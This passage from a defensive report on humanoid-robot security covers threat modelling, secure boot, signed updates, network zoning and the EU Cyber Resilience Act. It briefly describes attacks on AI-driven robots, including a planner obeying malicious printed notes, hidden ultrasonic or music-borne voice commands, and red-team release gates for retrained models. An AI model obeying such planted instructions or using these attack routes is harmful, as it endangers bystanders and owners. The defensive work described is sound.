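But the weaknesses that NCSC describes are common in robots. The weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and the agency warned that AI can find "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" in minutes. An API is an interface that programs use to send each other requests. One Unitree API let any account obtain another robot's key, and the Go1's remote-access tunnel depended on a key that outsiders recovered. A maker could once hope that nobody would bother to look for such mistakes in a product with a few thousand users.

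AI also weakens an assumption behind private disclosure. When researchers give a maker four months to repair a flaw, they are betting that no attacker will find it in the meantime. Suppose the chance of this is 2% a month. Over four months it adds up to

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ ≈ 8%

If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 15%, the chance over four months would be about 48%. A maker that fixed the flaw in one month would lower it to 15%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a schedule that was acceptable in 2025 may be too slow now.

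A robot can still be attacked after its maker releases a security update. An attacker can compare the old software with the new to find out what the maker changed, and AI makes this comparison faster. If the attacker then takes three days to develop a working attack and the owner installs updates once a month, the robot may be vulnerable for almost four weeks.

Robot makers can use AI to find flaws before they sell a product. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI is helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of Linux, had fixed more than 1,000 in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said this while warning that people had tolerated old vulnerabilities for far too long. Most humanoids run Linux, so their makers have to work out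 which of those fixes matter to their robots and deliver them. A small security team will struggle to do this every month, especially if the robot runs a version of Linux that no longer gets fixes.

NCSC also says that current attack tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. However, defenders can detect these tools only if they are monitoring for them.

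The pressure increased again on 1 December, when NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. It was responding to a test in which two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. A robot maker can fix an error on its own servers within hours, but before it releases a fix for the software that keeps a humanoid upright, it has to check that the robot can still walk.

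## How can a manufacturer build security in alongside capability?

Makers could have prevented most of the known software flaws in robots with methods already routine in phones. Some of these methods depend on hardware, so a maker has to choose them before it builds the first robot. Others, such as fixing flaws, continue until the last robot goes out of use.

### A threat model for a rented humanoid

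Threat modelling means working out who might attack a product, how they could reach it and what they could do, before choosing defences. Suppose a manufacturer is designing a humanoid, similar to Unitree's G1, that rental companies will send to shopping centres to greet visitors.

The design team starts by listing the assets, meaning everything worth protecting. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) lists them for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. The main asset is the robot together with its surroundings, including people and animals. For the rented humanoid, the list would also include recordings of visitors, the robot's keys, the shopping centres' networks and the maker's ability to update the whole fleet.

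Next come the entry points and the people who could reach them:

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What could happen | Design decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up | Any visitor within radio range | Root access | Pairing only after someone presses a button on the robot |
| Hand-held remote | Any visitor within radio range | A stranger steers the robot | A radio that can sign and number each command |
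| Cloud account | A previous renter, from anywhere | Live video, driving | Access that expires with the rental |
| Camera and microphones | Anyone in sight or earshot | A changed task | Strangers' words can stop the robot but not give it work |
| USB and debugging ports | Anyone alone with it in storage | Altered software | Debugging switched off at the factory |
| Updates and models | A supplier, or an intruder at the maker | Control of every robot | A signing key kept offline |

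The team then picks the three worst outcomes and works backwards from each:

- **An intruder makes the robot hit a visitor.** The shortest routes are Bluetooth and the remote. Because another flaw may give root access later, the robot also needs speed and force limits on an independent safety controller.
- **A malicious update reaches the whole fleet.** The attacker would probably start with the maker's own computers, so the team has to protect those as carefully as the robot.
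- **The robots record visitors for months without anyone noticing.** A stolen account or a misused support login would be enough. The team could add a recording light that software can't turn off, and a log of every remote session.

Developers can build on existing work. The ROS 2 project has a threat model that it applies to two real robots, the TurtleBot 3 and MARA. For robots with learned controllers, Liu and colleagues list 12 places where an attack can enter, including the model's supply chain, its long-term memory and messages from other robots. They classify each attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses rather than by the final damage, which helps designers see what to fix. If a robot hits someone after reading a malicious note, a speed limit reduces the injury, but the team also has to stop the planner from obeying such notes.

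Attacks can also spread from one part of a robot to another. Surve and colleagues describe an attacker who overwrites a part's low-level software through a debugging port. This distorts the robot's estimate of its own movement, which then misleads its decisions, with no further break-in. They estimate the remaining risk along such a path as

risk = P × w × (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)(1 − C₃)

where P is how easily the problem spreads, w is the weight of the attack, and each C is the share of attacks that the defences in one layer cover. One path on Digit scored 0.113 and one on Pepper 0.078, although Digit's overall security score was twice as high. The numbers depend on the same expert ratings as the overall scores, so a design team would probably get more from the list of paths.

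### A separate key and a checked start

A secure chip in each robot can generate a pair of keys during production. The private key never leaves the chip, and the factory signs a certificate that ties the public key to the robot's serial number. When the robot connects to the cloud, the chip proves the robot's identity by signing a fresh random number.

Giving each robot its own key would have kept UniPwn attackers from using one robot's key on all the others. Storing the key in a secure chip makes it much harder to copy than keeping it in ordinary storage. An intruder with root access can still use the chip to sign messages, so the maker also needs a way to block a hacked robot's certificate. The chip would not have fixed the flaw in SharkNinja's cloud, which let anyone with one vacuum's certificate send commands to the others.

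Secure boot makes sure that a robot starts only with its maker's software:

1. At the factory, the maker permanently records a fingerprint of its public key in the main chip, by burning tiny fuses.
2. When the robot is switched on, the chip runs a short program that nobody can change.
3. This program checks the maker's signature on the next program, the boot loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
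4. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way.
5. The operating system checks programs, settings and model files as it loads them.
6. If a check fails, the robot starts a minimal recovery system that can't move the motors.

Surve and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which some humanoids use, already support the early steps. A manufacturer that buys one mainly has to turn the feature on and protect its signing keys. Quarta and colleagues falsified the display of an ABB control unit, partly because the unit didn't check for a signature on its start-up software. The altered version remained after a restart.

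Secure boot protects a robot only while it starts. It would not have stopped UniBLEed, which attacked a genuine Unitree program that was already running, but a restart could then have removed any altered system software. Files that owners may change need separate protection. For example, Laflamme and Ruikai kept their code on the Go2 by attaching it to an owner's program.

Research customers also need to run software that the maker hasn't signed. The maker could let them add their own signing key once they press a button inside the robot, but still require its own signature on the balancing software and safety limits.

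### Updates that nobody can forge or reverse

A signature proves that an update came from the maker, but not that it is recent. If version 12 fixes a Bluetooth flaw, an attacker could reinstall version 11, whose signature is still valid, and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the robot stores the lowest version number it will accept in a counter that can only increase.

A typical update works as follows:

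1. The maker's build server assembles the programs and models and lists a fingerprint of each file.
2. Two employees approve the list, and a device that isn't connected to the cloud signs it.
3. The robot downloads the package into spare storage while the old version keeps running.
4. The robot checks the signature, the fingerprints and the version number.
5. Once somebody has seated the robot or hung it from a stand, it restarts and tests its sensors, joints and balance.
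6. If the tests fail, it returns to the old version. If they pass, it raises the lowest acceptable version.

If a robot raises its minimum allowed software version before testing an update, it could end up unable to walk with the new version and blocked from starting the old one.

Sometimes a problem appears only after a week of use. If version 12 makes the robot stumble on carpet, the maker can't send everyone back to version 11, because that would bring back the Bluetooth flaw that version 12 fixed. It has to release version 13, with the old walking model and the repaired Bluetooth program. This is much easier if models and programs have separate version numbers.

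Signing software updates adds little data. Surve and colleagues cite an update system for connected vehicles that tied its keys to a secure chip and added only kilobytes to each update. Running the system takes more effort, because someone has to guard the signing key for as long as the robots are in use. If an attacker alters the software before the manufacturer signs it, every robot will accept the altered version. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by building the same version on two separate computers and comparing the fingerprints of the two builds.

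### Limiting what each program can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs. DDS Security can enforce this for messages on the robot's internal network, but writing permissions for dozens of programs by hand is slow. *SROS2* (2022), a paper on the security tools for ROS 2, describes how a developer can instead run the robot normally while the tools record which topics each program uses, then turn this record into a first set of permissions. The developer then enforces the permissions, checks which messages the robot blocked and corrects the list. The test runs have to include rare situations such as a fall or a low battery, or the robot may block a necessary message in an emergency. If a malicious program is running during the recording, it will get permissions too.

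Robot developers often install packages written by strangers, and these can be harmful. For *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021), researchers uploaded two packages to the ROS platform that looked like ordinary tools for controlling and monitoring a small robot. The control tool sent harmful speed commands at certain moments. The monitoring tool changed the robot's destination to an area with poor reception, where the robot lost contact with the server it relied on and stopped. Permissions would have prevented the second attack, because a monitoring tool has no need to set destinations. But a control tool needs permission to send speed commands, so the robot also needs rules about the commands themselves, such as a speed limit.

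A manufacturer also has to know what software its robots run. A software bill of materials is an inventory that lists every component and its version. When someone publishes a flaw in a chip driver or a DDS library, the manufacturer can use the inventory to find the affected robots in minutes. For each AI model, the inventory should record where it came from, who approved it and the file's fingerprint. The robot can then be set to load only models listed in the signed inventory.

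### Does safer code slow a robot down?

Writing the software in Rust would have prevented UniBLEed's buffer overflow. Rust checks most memory use when the developer compiles the program and the rest while it runs, whereas C and C++ leave these checks to the programmer. *Veloxity* (2026), a paper on drone software, reports that Rust runs at speeds similar to C and C++ even with these checks.

Surve and colleagues give a less favourable figure, saying that rewriting vision and position-tracking code in Rust for NAO, a small humanoid, increased processor time by about 6%. They cite *Advancing humanoid robotics with Rust* (Schmidt, Sieck and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract gives no percentage and says that the framework's runtime overhead on a NAO "has little impact". That overhead comes from the framework that runs and connects the robot's programs, which is different from the overhead of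 using Rust instead of C++. The 6% is therefore weak evidence about what a maker would lose by switching languages. Better evidence is scarce, since *Veloxity* reports that no published study has compared Rust with the usual alternatives in drone firmware.

The practical obstacles may be larger. ROS 2 comes with libraries for C++ and Python, but Rust developers depend on community libraries, as *A first look at ROS 2 applications written in asynchronous Rust* (2025) explains. Rust programs also have to work with the manufacturer's existing software. HULKs, the robot football team behind the NAO framework, is moving its Rust code to a commercial humanoid, the Booster K1. Blum (2026) describes connecting the code to Booster's ROS 2 programs as part of the team's main challenge for the season.

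A maker could start by rewriting the programs that process data from strangers, such as Bluetooth messages and images, without rewriting everything in Rust. Surve and colleagues mention a flaw in OpenCV, a widely used vision library, that let a specially made image file cause a buffer overflow. Rust would not have prevented UniPwn's command injection or the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud, because neither was a memory error.

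### How quickly can a robot detect an intruder?

Some attacks will get past these measures, so a maker may also want the robot to detect them. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues built a monitor for ROS 2 that checks the robot's programs and messages against a set of rules. If a program breaks a rule, the monitor can sound an alarm, turn off the camera or stop the robot.

They tested it on a TIAGo acting as a receptionist at a party, with more than 56 programs and 213 topics. In one test, a program that was only supposed to record video tried to send the robot into a forbidden area. In another, the same program sent a message containing malicious code. They repeated each test ten times. The last column shows how far the robot could travel at its top speed of 1.5 metres a second during the average reaction time.

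| Test | Interval between the monitor's checks | Average reaction | Distance at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden destination | 0.1 s | 0.83 s | 1.2 m |
| Malicious message, one topic monitored | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.2 m |
| Malicious message, one topic monitored | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 0.5 m |
| Malicious message, almost all topics monitored | 0.1 s | 3.80 s | 5.7 m |
| Malicious message, almost all topics monitored | 0.5 s | 1.95 s | 2.9 m |

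Surve and colleagues summarise the reaction time as 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, but that range is too narrow. The lower figure matches the test with the forbidden destination, and the upper one may be the 1.19-second median from the last row.

The original paper also has errors in its results for the slowest test. It gives a worst-case travel distance of less than 3 metres, but the robot could cover 5.7 metres in the average reaction time of 3.80 seconds. The reported standard deviation of 23 seconds is impossible, because ten reaction times with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 12 seconds. The median was 1.09 seconds, so one or two very slow runs probably raised the average.

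Monitoring more topics clearly slowed the system down. The team excluded one stream of depth-camera data because it was so large that subscribing to it slowed the whole robot. The monitor also ran on its own powerful laptop, which a humanoid would have to carry or replace with a spare processor.

Other detectors have similar delays. In *ROSpace* (2024), a collection of attack data from a ROS 2 system, a detector took an average of 0.18 seconds to notice one flooding attack and 6.74 seconds to notice another attack. Delays like these are short enough to limit spying, and in a separate TIAGo test, an intruder got less than a second of video before the camera turned off. But the delays are too long to stop a punch, so a separate safety controller has to do that by limiting the robot's speed and force.

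### IEC 62443 and its four security levels

IEC 62443 is a family of international security standards for industrial control systems. Two parts apply directly to manufacturers. Part 4-1 covers how they develop and support a product, and part 4-2 covers the security capabilities the product must have.

Part 4-1 has 47 requirements in eight areas: managing security work, setting requirements, designing, programming, testing, handling reported flaws, delivering updates and writing user instructions. For example, a company has to keep a threat model and give outsiders a way to report flaws. Finisterre would not have needed to email 13 Unitree addresses if Unitree had met the reporting requirement in early 2025.

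Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for logins, permissions, software integrity, encryption, network traffic, event logs and resistance to overload. They become stricter over four security levels, which the standard defines by the kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Example of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | The device checks that its start-up software is intact |
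| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple tools and general skills | The device checks who made its start-up software and updates |
| 3 | A skilled attacker who knows control systems and has moderate resources | Hardware protects the device's keys |
| 4 | A similar attacker with large resources and strong motivation | Two people have to approve certain actions |

Laflamme's attack on the G1 took the skills of a level 3 attacker. But once somebody publishes a working attack, people with much less skill can repeat it, and AI tools reduce the skill needed even further. Makers should therefore choose a level mainly by how much harm an attack could do. For a humanoid that works among the public, level 2 looks like a minimum, and level 3 is more suitable for keys, updates and motor control.

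Following industrial guidance isn't enough by itself. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), which Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote, describes a simulated attack on a group of industrial robots. A protective product kept the attackers from breaking into some robots directly, but they hijacked two of those robots by taking over the computers that controlled them. The paper recommends protecting both the robots and their ROS network, starting in development and continuing after the sale. Alias Robotics made the product, so the company had an interest in the result.

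### When the model changes every few weeks

A humanoid needs many of the same security measures as an industrial controller, including separate keys, signed updates, an inventory and a way to receive reports. But a robot maker may retrain a model every few weeks, while an industrial controller may run almost the same software for years.

Part 4-1 requires a company to review a released product's threat model at least once a year, but a robot could receive a dozen new AI models in that time. The sorting experiment with printed notes showed how differently models can react to the same attack, so a good result for one model is not good evidence about its replacement.

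Some of the standard's methods also fit models poorly. Code review doesn't work on a model's parameters, and checking the input's format doesn't catch a photograph of a malicious note, because the photograph's format is valid.

The maker can instead repeat a fixed set of attacks on every new model, and add new attacks each time so that the model doesn't just learn the old ones. The number of trials limits what such a test can establish. If an attack fails in all n trials, the maker can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about

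3 ÷ n

If an attack fails in all 30 trials, its success rate could still be as high as 10%. If it fails in all 300, the rate is probably below 1%. Even at 1%, if visitors tried the attack 1,000 times a year across the fleet, about ten attempts would succeed. These estimates are valid only if the trials resemble real attacks, and an attacker can search for a wording that the maker never tried.

Frequent retraining is another reason to keep the safety controller separate. If the controller's limits don't depend on the model, the maker can replace the model without rechecking them each time. A certificate for the development process could also remain valid as models change, whereas a certificate for one product version may not cover the next.

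### A release gate for voice control

When a robot gains a new capability, its maker needs to add new security tests as well as repeat the old ones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, arranges robots by capability, from devices that only sense to robots with memory and tools. Each step adds new kinds of attack, and attacks on the simpler parts can still affect the more advanced ones. A maker could therefore decide on each new capability separately and require it to pass a security check before release.

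For voice control, the gate could work like this:

1. **Describe the change.** Anyone within earshot can now send the robot input, and the robot may store recordings of them.
2. **Review the threats.** Surve and colleagues cite researchers who gave voice assistants commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear, and by laser through a closed window. Others hid commands in music.
3. **Limit what a voice can do.** Anyone may say "stop". Only a registered user may assign tasks, and a risky task needs confirmation on that user's phone.
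4. **Attack it.** People who didn't build the feature try to misuse it, with a pass mark that the company set beforehand. For example, no stranger's command may start a movement in 300 varied attempts.
5. **Release it gradually.** A few robots get the feature first, and the maker can turn it off remotely without disabling anything else.
6. **Test it again** after every retraining, and repeat the whole review if voice commands gain new powers, such as opening doors.

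The review should also cover attacks that work by persuading people. In one experiment that Surve and colleagues mention, a Pepper robot persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device. A robot that can hold a conversation might therefore help an intruder get into a building's computers, even if the robot never touches them.

No published evidence yet shows that such gates reduce attacks on humanoids. They probably help mainly by requiring someone to decide, before the sale, whether the risk is acceptable. This works only if that person can delay a release, which is difficult for a manager who also has to meet the launch date.

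### Support and retirement

After the sale, the maker has to receive reports, repair flaws and tell owners about them. It should also state when updates will end.

Robots often change hands, so a factory reset should erase recordings, maps, voice profiles and Wi-Fi passwords, and create a new pairing key. The cloud service should remove the old owner's access at the same time. Otherwise a previous user who kept a key could regain access. When someone scraps a robot, the maker should cancel its certificate so that nobody can use its parts to log in.

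Some of today's humanoid companies will probably close while their robots are still in use. A company could prepare a final signed update that lets owners run the robot without its cloud, or arrange for another firm to take over the signing key.

### What makers have committed to

Makers whose robots researchers have broken into have made limited public commitments to security, most of them after a problem. Unitree now pays researchers for reporting flaws, but this doesn't oblige the company to fix them by a certain date. Yarbo has promised tighter rules for remote access, but owners have to trust the company's own checks.

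When a manufacturer lists certificates, such as DJI's three for its Romo vacuum, a buyer should also ask whether each one covers the robot, the phone app, the cloud or only the company's development process, and which version the assessors examined.

### Can a small company afford this?

A start-up with 30 engineers may object that it can't follow 47 requirements and still release a robot before its money runs out. Threat reviews and tests do take engineers away from other work, and protecting keys and assessing new flaws are never finished. If customers demanded expensive certificates, large companies could comply more easily than start-ups.

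However, many of the tools are free or already in the parts that robot makers buy. ROS 2 includes security features, and Jetson computers support secure boot. Small teams can rewrite their software too. Team HULKs (2022) began replacing its C++ code with Rust in late 2021 and was publishing weekly versions by the next year's RoboCup competition. A company might need longer, because paying customers would not accept some faults that a robot football team can tolerate.

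There are few public figures on the cost of adding security to a humanoid after its sale. Unitree's repairs suggest that fixing software at that stage can be manageable, but that fixing hardware, such as the G1's unencrypted remote control, may be impossible or require a recall.

In a hypothetical run of 10,000 robots, adding a secure chip and a better radio at $10 per robot would cost $100,000. If the maker left them out and later had to recall every robot to replace a circuit board, at $300 per robot, it would pay $3 million. Including the parts from the start is cheaper on average if the chance of such a recall is more than about 3%.

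Before production, a small company should settle whatever it can't change later: the secure chip, secure boot, a radio that supports encryption, enough storage for two software versions and a physical way to cut power. Before the first sale, it needs signed updates, logins on every connection and a monitored address for security reports. It can add detailed permissions, intrusion detection and formal certification as it grows. It can also postpone risky capabilities, such as taking orders from any voice, until it has the staff to test them.

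## What can buyers and operators do with the robots they have?

An owner can't add a secure chip to a robot or rewrite its Bluetooth program, but can control which machines the robot connects to, who gives it orders and how people stop it. Industrial plants have a similar problem with old controllers that execute any command they receive, and protect them mainly by limiting what can reach them. CIIRC and eSecurity Planet's *OT Security* both advise treating a humanoid as operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) rather than as an office computer.

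### Zones and conduits

Part 3-2 of IEC 62443, the family of industrial security standards, describes how to divide a site into zones and conduits. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance, defines a zone as a group of equipment with similar risks, functions or locations. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and need the same protection.

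The American edition, ISA (2020), has seven steps. The operator defines the system and its access points, roughly estimates the risks, divides the system into zones and conduits, and compares the risks with what the company will tolerate. Where a risk is too high, the operator studies it in detail and sets a target security level. Finally, the operator writes down the requirements and gets the site owner's approval. Part 3-3 lists the technical features a system needs for each security level.

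An operator can group the equipment by what would happen if someone tampered with each machine or shut it down. *Security Segmentation in a Small Manufacturing Environment* (Powell, Hoyt and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking whether an unauthorised change could injure someone, whether production or sales would stop, how long the business could manage without the machine, and whether it holds sensitive data.

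Firewalls then block all traffic between zones except what the work requires. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its guide SP 800-82 that firewalls allow connections only between neighbouring zones. It also suggests making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic.

### A warehouse with five humanoids

Suppose a warehouse has five humanoids that carry boxes, a fleet server that assigns their jobs, and 20 office computers. The maker's cloud provides updates and remote support. At first, everything in the building shares one Wi-Fi network. The operator could divide it like this:

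| Zone | Contents | Worst likely result of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Five humanoids | An injury |
| Safety | The controller for stop buttons and light curtains | An injury that staff can't prevent |
| Control | The fleet server | Misuse of all five robots |
| Buffer | A relay for outside connections | A route into the control zone |
| Records | A log server | Loss of evidence |
| Office | 20 computers | Theft of customer data, lost orders |

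The maker's cloud is outside all of these zones, because the warehouse doesn't control it. The firewall permits only these connections:

| From | To | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Fleet server | The robot's own status, with its jobs sent back in reply |
| Safety controller | Robots | Stop signals |
| Office order system | Fleet server | New orders and progress reports |
| Fleet server | Relay | Fault reports and update requests |
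| Relay | Maker's cloud | The same, to named addresses only |
| Maker's support staff | Relay | A session that the warehouse opens for a limited time |
| Robots, servers and firewall | Log server | New records, with no way to delete old ones |

The robots also need protection from one another. Traffic within a zone doesn't pass through the firewall between zones, so the operator has to turn on a Wi-Fi setting that stops devices from connecting to each other directly. Robots that coordinate their work through direct messages would then have to send them through the fleet server.

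Now suppose an intruder gains root access to robot 3:

| What the intruder tries | On the shared network | With zones |
|---|---|---|
| Moving robot 3 or using its cameras | Possible | Possible |
| Attacking the other robots over Wi-Fi | Can connect to all four | Can't connect |
| Attacking the fleet server | Can try every open service | Can try only the job service |
| Attacking the office | Can connect to 20 computers | Can't connect |
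| Sending video out over the warehouse network | Possible | Difficult, unless permitted traffic can hide it |
| Attacking a nearby robot over Bluetooth | Possible | Possible |

On the shared network, robot 3 can connect to 25 other machines in the building. With zones, it can connect only to the fleet server and the log server. The fleet server is now the most important machine to protect, because a flaw in its job service could give the intruder control of all five robots. The server should accept nothing from robot 3 except reports about robot 3, and staff should never use it for email or web browsing.

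Zones don't control every radio link. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* warns that an unsecured radio link is part of the network's edge, even though it may be missing from the site's network diagram. If the robots were G1s with the old firmware, the firewall would keep an infected office computer from exploiting their local-network flaw, but it could not block UniBLEed's Bluetooth route. An attacker using that route might move the robot to another Wi-Fi network, where the warehouse's firewall has no effect. The fleet server should therefore alert staff when a robot disappears from the network.

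A security measure must not block a safety function. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for industrial software, lists "fail close" among the requirements for zone boundaries. A firewall that fails this way blocks all traffic, including any stop signal routed through it. The stop signal should have its own link, and the robot should halt when that link drops.

Powell and colleagues give no ideal number of zones. More zones reduce the risk but take more work to manage, so a warehouse with one part-time technician might do better with three well-maintained zones than six neglected ones.

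### What stops working without the cloud?

Cutting the robot off from the internet is the best protection against data leaving the building, but according to CIIRC, the owner also loses remote management, automatic updates and some AI functions. A G1 probably couldn't hold a conversation, because its chat program uses an outside server. CIIRC recommends running speech and planning models on a local computer in the robot's own zone, but this requires technical staff and a robot that can use such a computer.

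CIIRC considers removing the telemetry from a robot's software worthwhile only for organisations that can maintain the software themselves, since doing so voids the warranty and can disable the official app and updates. On the G1, the telemetry programs restarted automatically when researchers tried to disable them.

A less drastic option is to permit only the connections the robot needs. The operator records the robot's traffic from its first startup through a normal working day, finds out what each connection is for, and blocks those that aren't needed. NIST describes industrial traffic as more predictable than office traffic, so later changes should be easy to notice.

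An operator can see where a robot sends data and how much it sends, even if the traffic is encrypted. The volume could help distinguish status reports from continuous video. The status reports that researchers captured from a G1 would add up to about 1.3 megabytes a day, while continuous video at 1 megabit a second would come to nearly 11 gigabytes.

NCSC also advises opening connections only when someone needs them. If the warehouse opens the maker's support connection for one hour a week, attackers can use it only 0.6% of the time. Updates also need a regular time slot, or the robot will keep its old flaws. If the maker no longer supplies updates, NCSC considers isolation temporary and advises setting a date to replace the product.

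### Radios, people and records

After UniPwn became public, BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* advised owners to turn Bluetooth off except during set-up. This would also have blocked UniBLEed's Bluetooth route. Some robots may not offer the setting, and an intruder with root access could turn Bluetooth back on. An owner can check whether Bluetooth is off by searching for the robot from a phone, although some devices don't appear in the search even when Bluetooth is on.

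Each operator should have a personal account, which the company closes when that person leaves. Operators should turn off voice control if a robot doesn't need it for its job. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) describes demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, where spoken commands could hijack robots and attacks could spread by short-range radio to nearby robots that weren't in use. These demonstrations are a reason to switch robots off completely in storage. Recorded Future sells security monitoring, so it benefits from concern about such attacks.

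Distance protects people when a robot is slow to respond to a stop signal. If a robot walks at 1 metre a second towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, and takes 1.3 seconds to stop, the gap between them shrinks by about 3.4 metres in that time. The safe distance should also include the robot's height, in case it falls forward. If an intruder has disabled the stop signal, people need a barrier or a way to cut the power.

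The warehouse can install each update on one robot first, check that the robot still walks and lifts properly, and then update the other four. Staff should read the maker's release notes as well as public lists of flaws, because the lists may not mention a new fix.

Operators should send the robot's logs to a separate server, because an intruder with root access can delete any stored on the robot. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) recommends recording successful and failed logins, software updates, changed settings and attempts to alter the logs. Even if the robot records none of this, the firewall can log which addresses the robot contacts.

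### Practising a stop

Staff need to know what to do if a robot starts behaving strangely, even before they know whether the cause is an attack. They could practise these steps:

1. Move people away and trigger the emergency stop. If the robot ignores it, cut the power from a safe distance, if the equipment allows this, and expect the robot to fall.
2. Stop the other robots of the same model, because they may have the same flaw.
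3. Disconnect the robot zone from the rest of the network. If the stop signal uses the network, do this only after the robots have stopped.
4. Save the logs and call the maker and a security specialist.
5. Continue the work by hand.
6. Reinstall clean software and replace passwords and keys before using the robots again.

Cutting the power can erase evidence from the robot's memory, but preventing an injury is more important.

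A practice run also shows whether the business can manage without its robots. In a fictional example from Recorded Future, a munitions factory withdraws 100 hacked humanoids and stops production for weeks. If the warehouse's five robots each carry 40 boxes an hour, the manager has to know who will carry those 200 boxes an hour without them.

### Selling or returning a robot

ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* includes deleting sensitive data when a system goes out of use. The owner should remove the robot from the cloud account, reset it and check that its maps and recordings are gone. Changing the building's Wi-Fi password is also sensible, since a reset may not erase every copy of it.

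A buyer of a used robot should reset it, even if the seller already has, install the latest software and ask the maker to confirm that no earlier account still has access. If the seller can't remove the robot from an old account, the buyer should not complete the purchase.

### Six questions for a seller

Most of these questions adapt CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025), a checklist for industrial buyers.

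| Question | Answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|
| What data does the robot send, to whom, and what stops working if I block it? | "Only diagnostics", with no list of data or addresses |
| Does each robot have its own keys and passwords, and can I change the passwords? | "The password is in the manual" |
| Until what date will I get free security updates, and how does the robot check that they are genuine? | "For the life of the product", or "The updates are encrypted" |
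| Does it record logins and changes, and can I send the records to my own server? | "That comes with the premium plan" |
| Where can I report a flaw, and which flaws have you fixed recently? | "Nobody has ever found one" |
| How can I stop the robot if someone has taken over its main computer? | "Use the stop button in the app" |

Encryption doesn't prove who made an update, so "the updates are encrypted" is a poor answer from a vendor. The US National Vulnerability Database lists a flaw of this kind in Unitree's firmware.

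A company should put the answers in the contract and test some of them before paying the full price. For example, it can record the robot's network traffic for a day or ask for a demonstration without internet access. It should also check that the warranty still applies if it puts a firewall in front of the robot.

### Homes, laboratories and factories

A household needs fewer than six zones. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises keeping smart devices on their own Wi-Fi and updating apps and firmware. Many routers offer a guest network for this, although the phone app may then have to reach the robot through the cloud. A password used nowhere else protects against credential stuffing, which Ecovacs blamed for the hijacking of its vacuums. The household can also switch the robot off when nobody needs it, or at least keep it out of bedrooms.

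A university laboratory usually has the skills to inspect the robot's traffic, but its users need low-level access and change every term. The laboratory can give each robot a small network without internet access and have students connect through one well-maintained computer instead of their own laptops. That computer should require personal logins. The laboratory should also reinstall the robot's software between projects, since a student may have left a program or an open login on it.

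A factory has the most to lose from an injury or a stopped production line, so it needs the full set of zones, a separate safety network, outside logs and regular practice runs. It also has the most bargaining power with makers, especially if it orders dozens of robots.

### Where isolation doesn't help

Isolation gives much less protection if the robot needs the cloud for every task. The firewall has to leave that connection open, and commands can come back through it even if only the robot may start it. In the SharkNinja case, malicious commands could have reached the vacuums this way, and a firewall would probably have let them through because the traffic would have gone to the usual address. An owner who needs the cloud therefore depends on the maker's checks, and can mainly limit which rooms the robot enters and what it can reach.

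A firewall also can't block a misleading sign, because the text reaches the robot through its camera. Operators can keep robots away from places where strangers could put up notes, require a person to approve risky actions, and turn off functions that the job doesn't need. If the warehouse's robots can't unlock doors, a note telling them to unlock one won't work, even if the planner tries to follow it.

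## What do laws and standards require of robot makers?

Of the three largest markets, only the European Union has security rules written for nearly every connected product, and most of those rules take effect during 2027. The United States mainly restricts where new robots come from, and China relies on general data and vulnerability laws while it develops standards for humanoids.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

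The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to other devices or networks, wherever the maker is based. It also covers any cloud service the maker provides that the product needs. Under Article 71, *Entry into force and application* (2024), makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

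A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its robot now has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as a break-in at the servers that build a robot's updates.

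The reporting deadline starts only when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's discovery alone doesn't trigger it. The hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums would probably have qualified. UniPwn and UniBLEed apparently would not, since no malicious use of either is publicly known. A maker whose robots keep no security logs may never get the evidence that would oblige it to report.

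The main duties address many of the failures that researchers have found in robots:

| Duty from December 2027 | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sell no product with known exploitable flaws | Robots that ship with outdated components |
| Prevent unauthorised access | UniBLEed's missing ownership check |
| Protect commands and programs from tampering | The G1's unencrypted remote control |
| Process only the data the product needs | The disputed telemetry of the G1 |
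| Record security-relevant activity | Attacks that leave no trace |
| Let users erase all data and settings | Second-hand robots that keep old recordings |
| Publish a contact address for reports | Finisterre's emails to 13 Unitree addresses |

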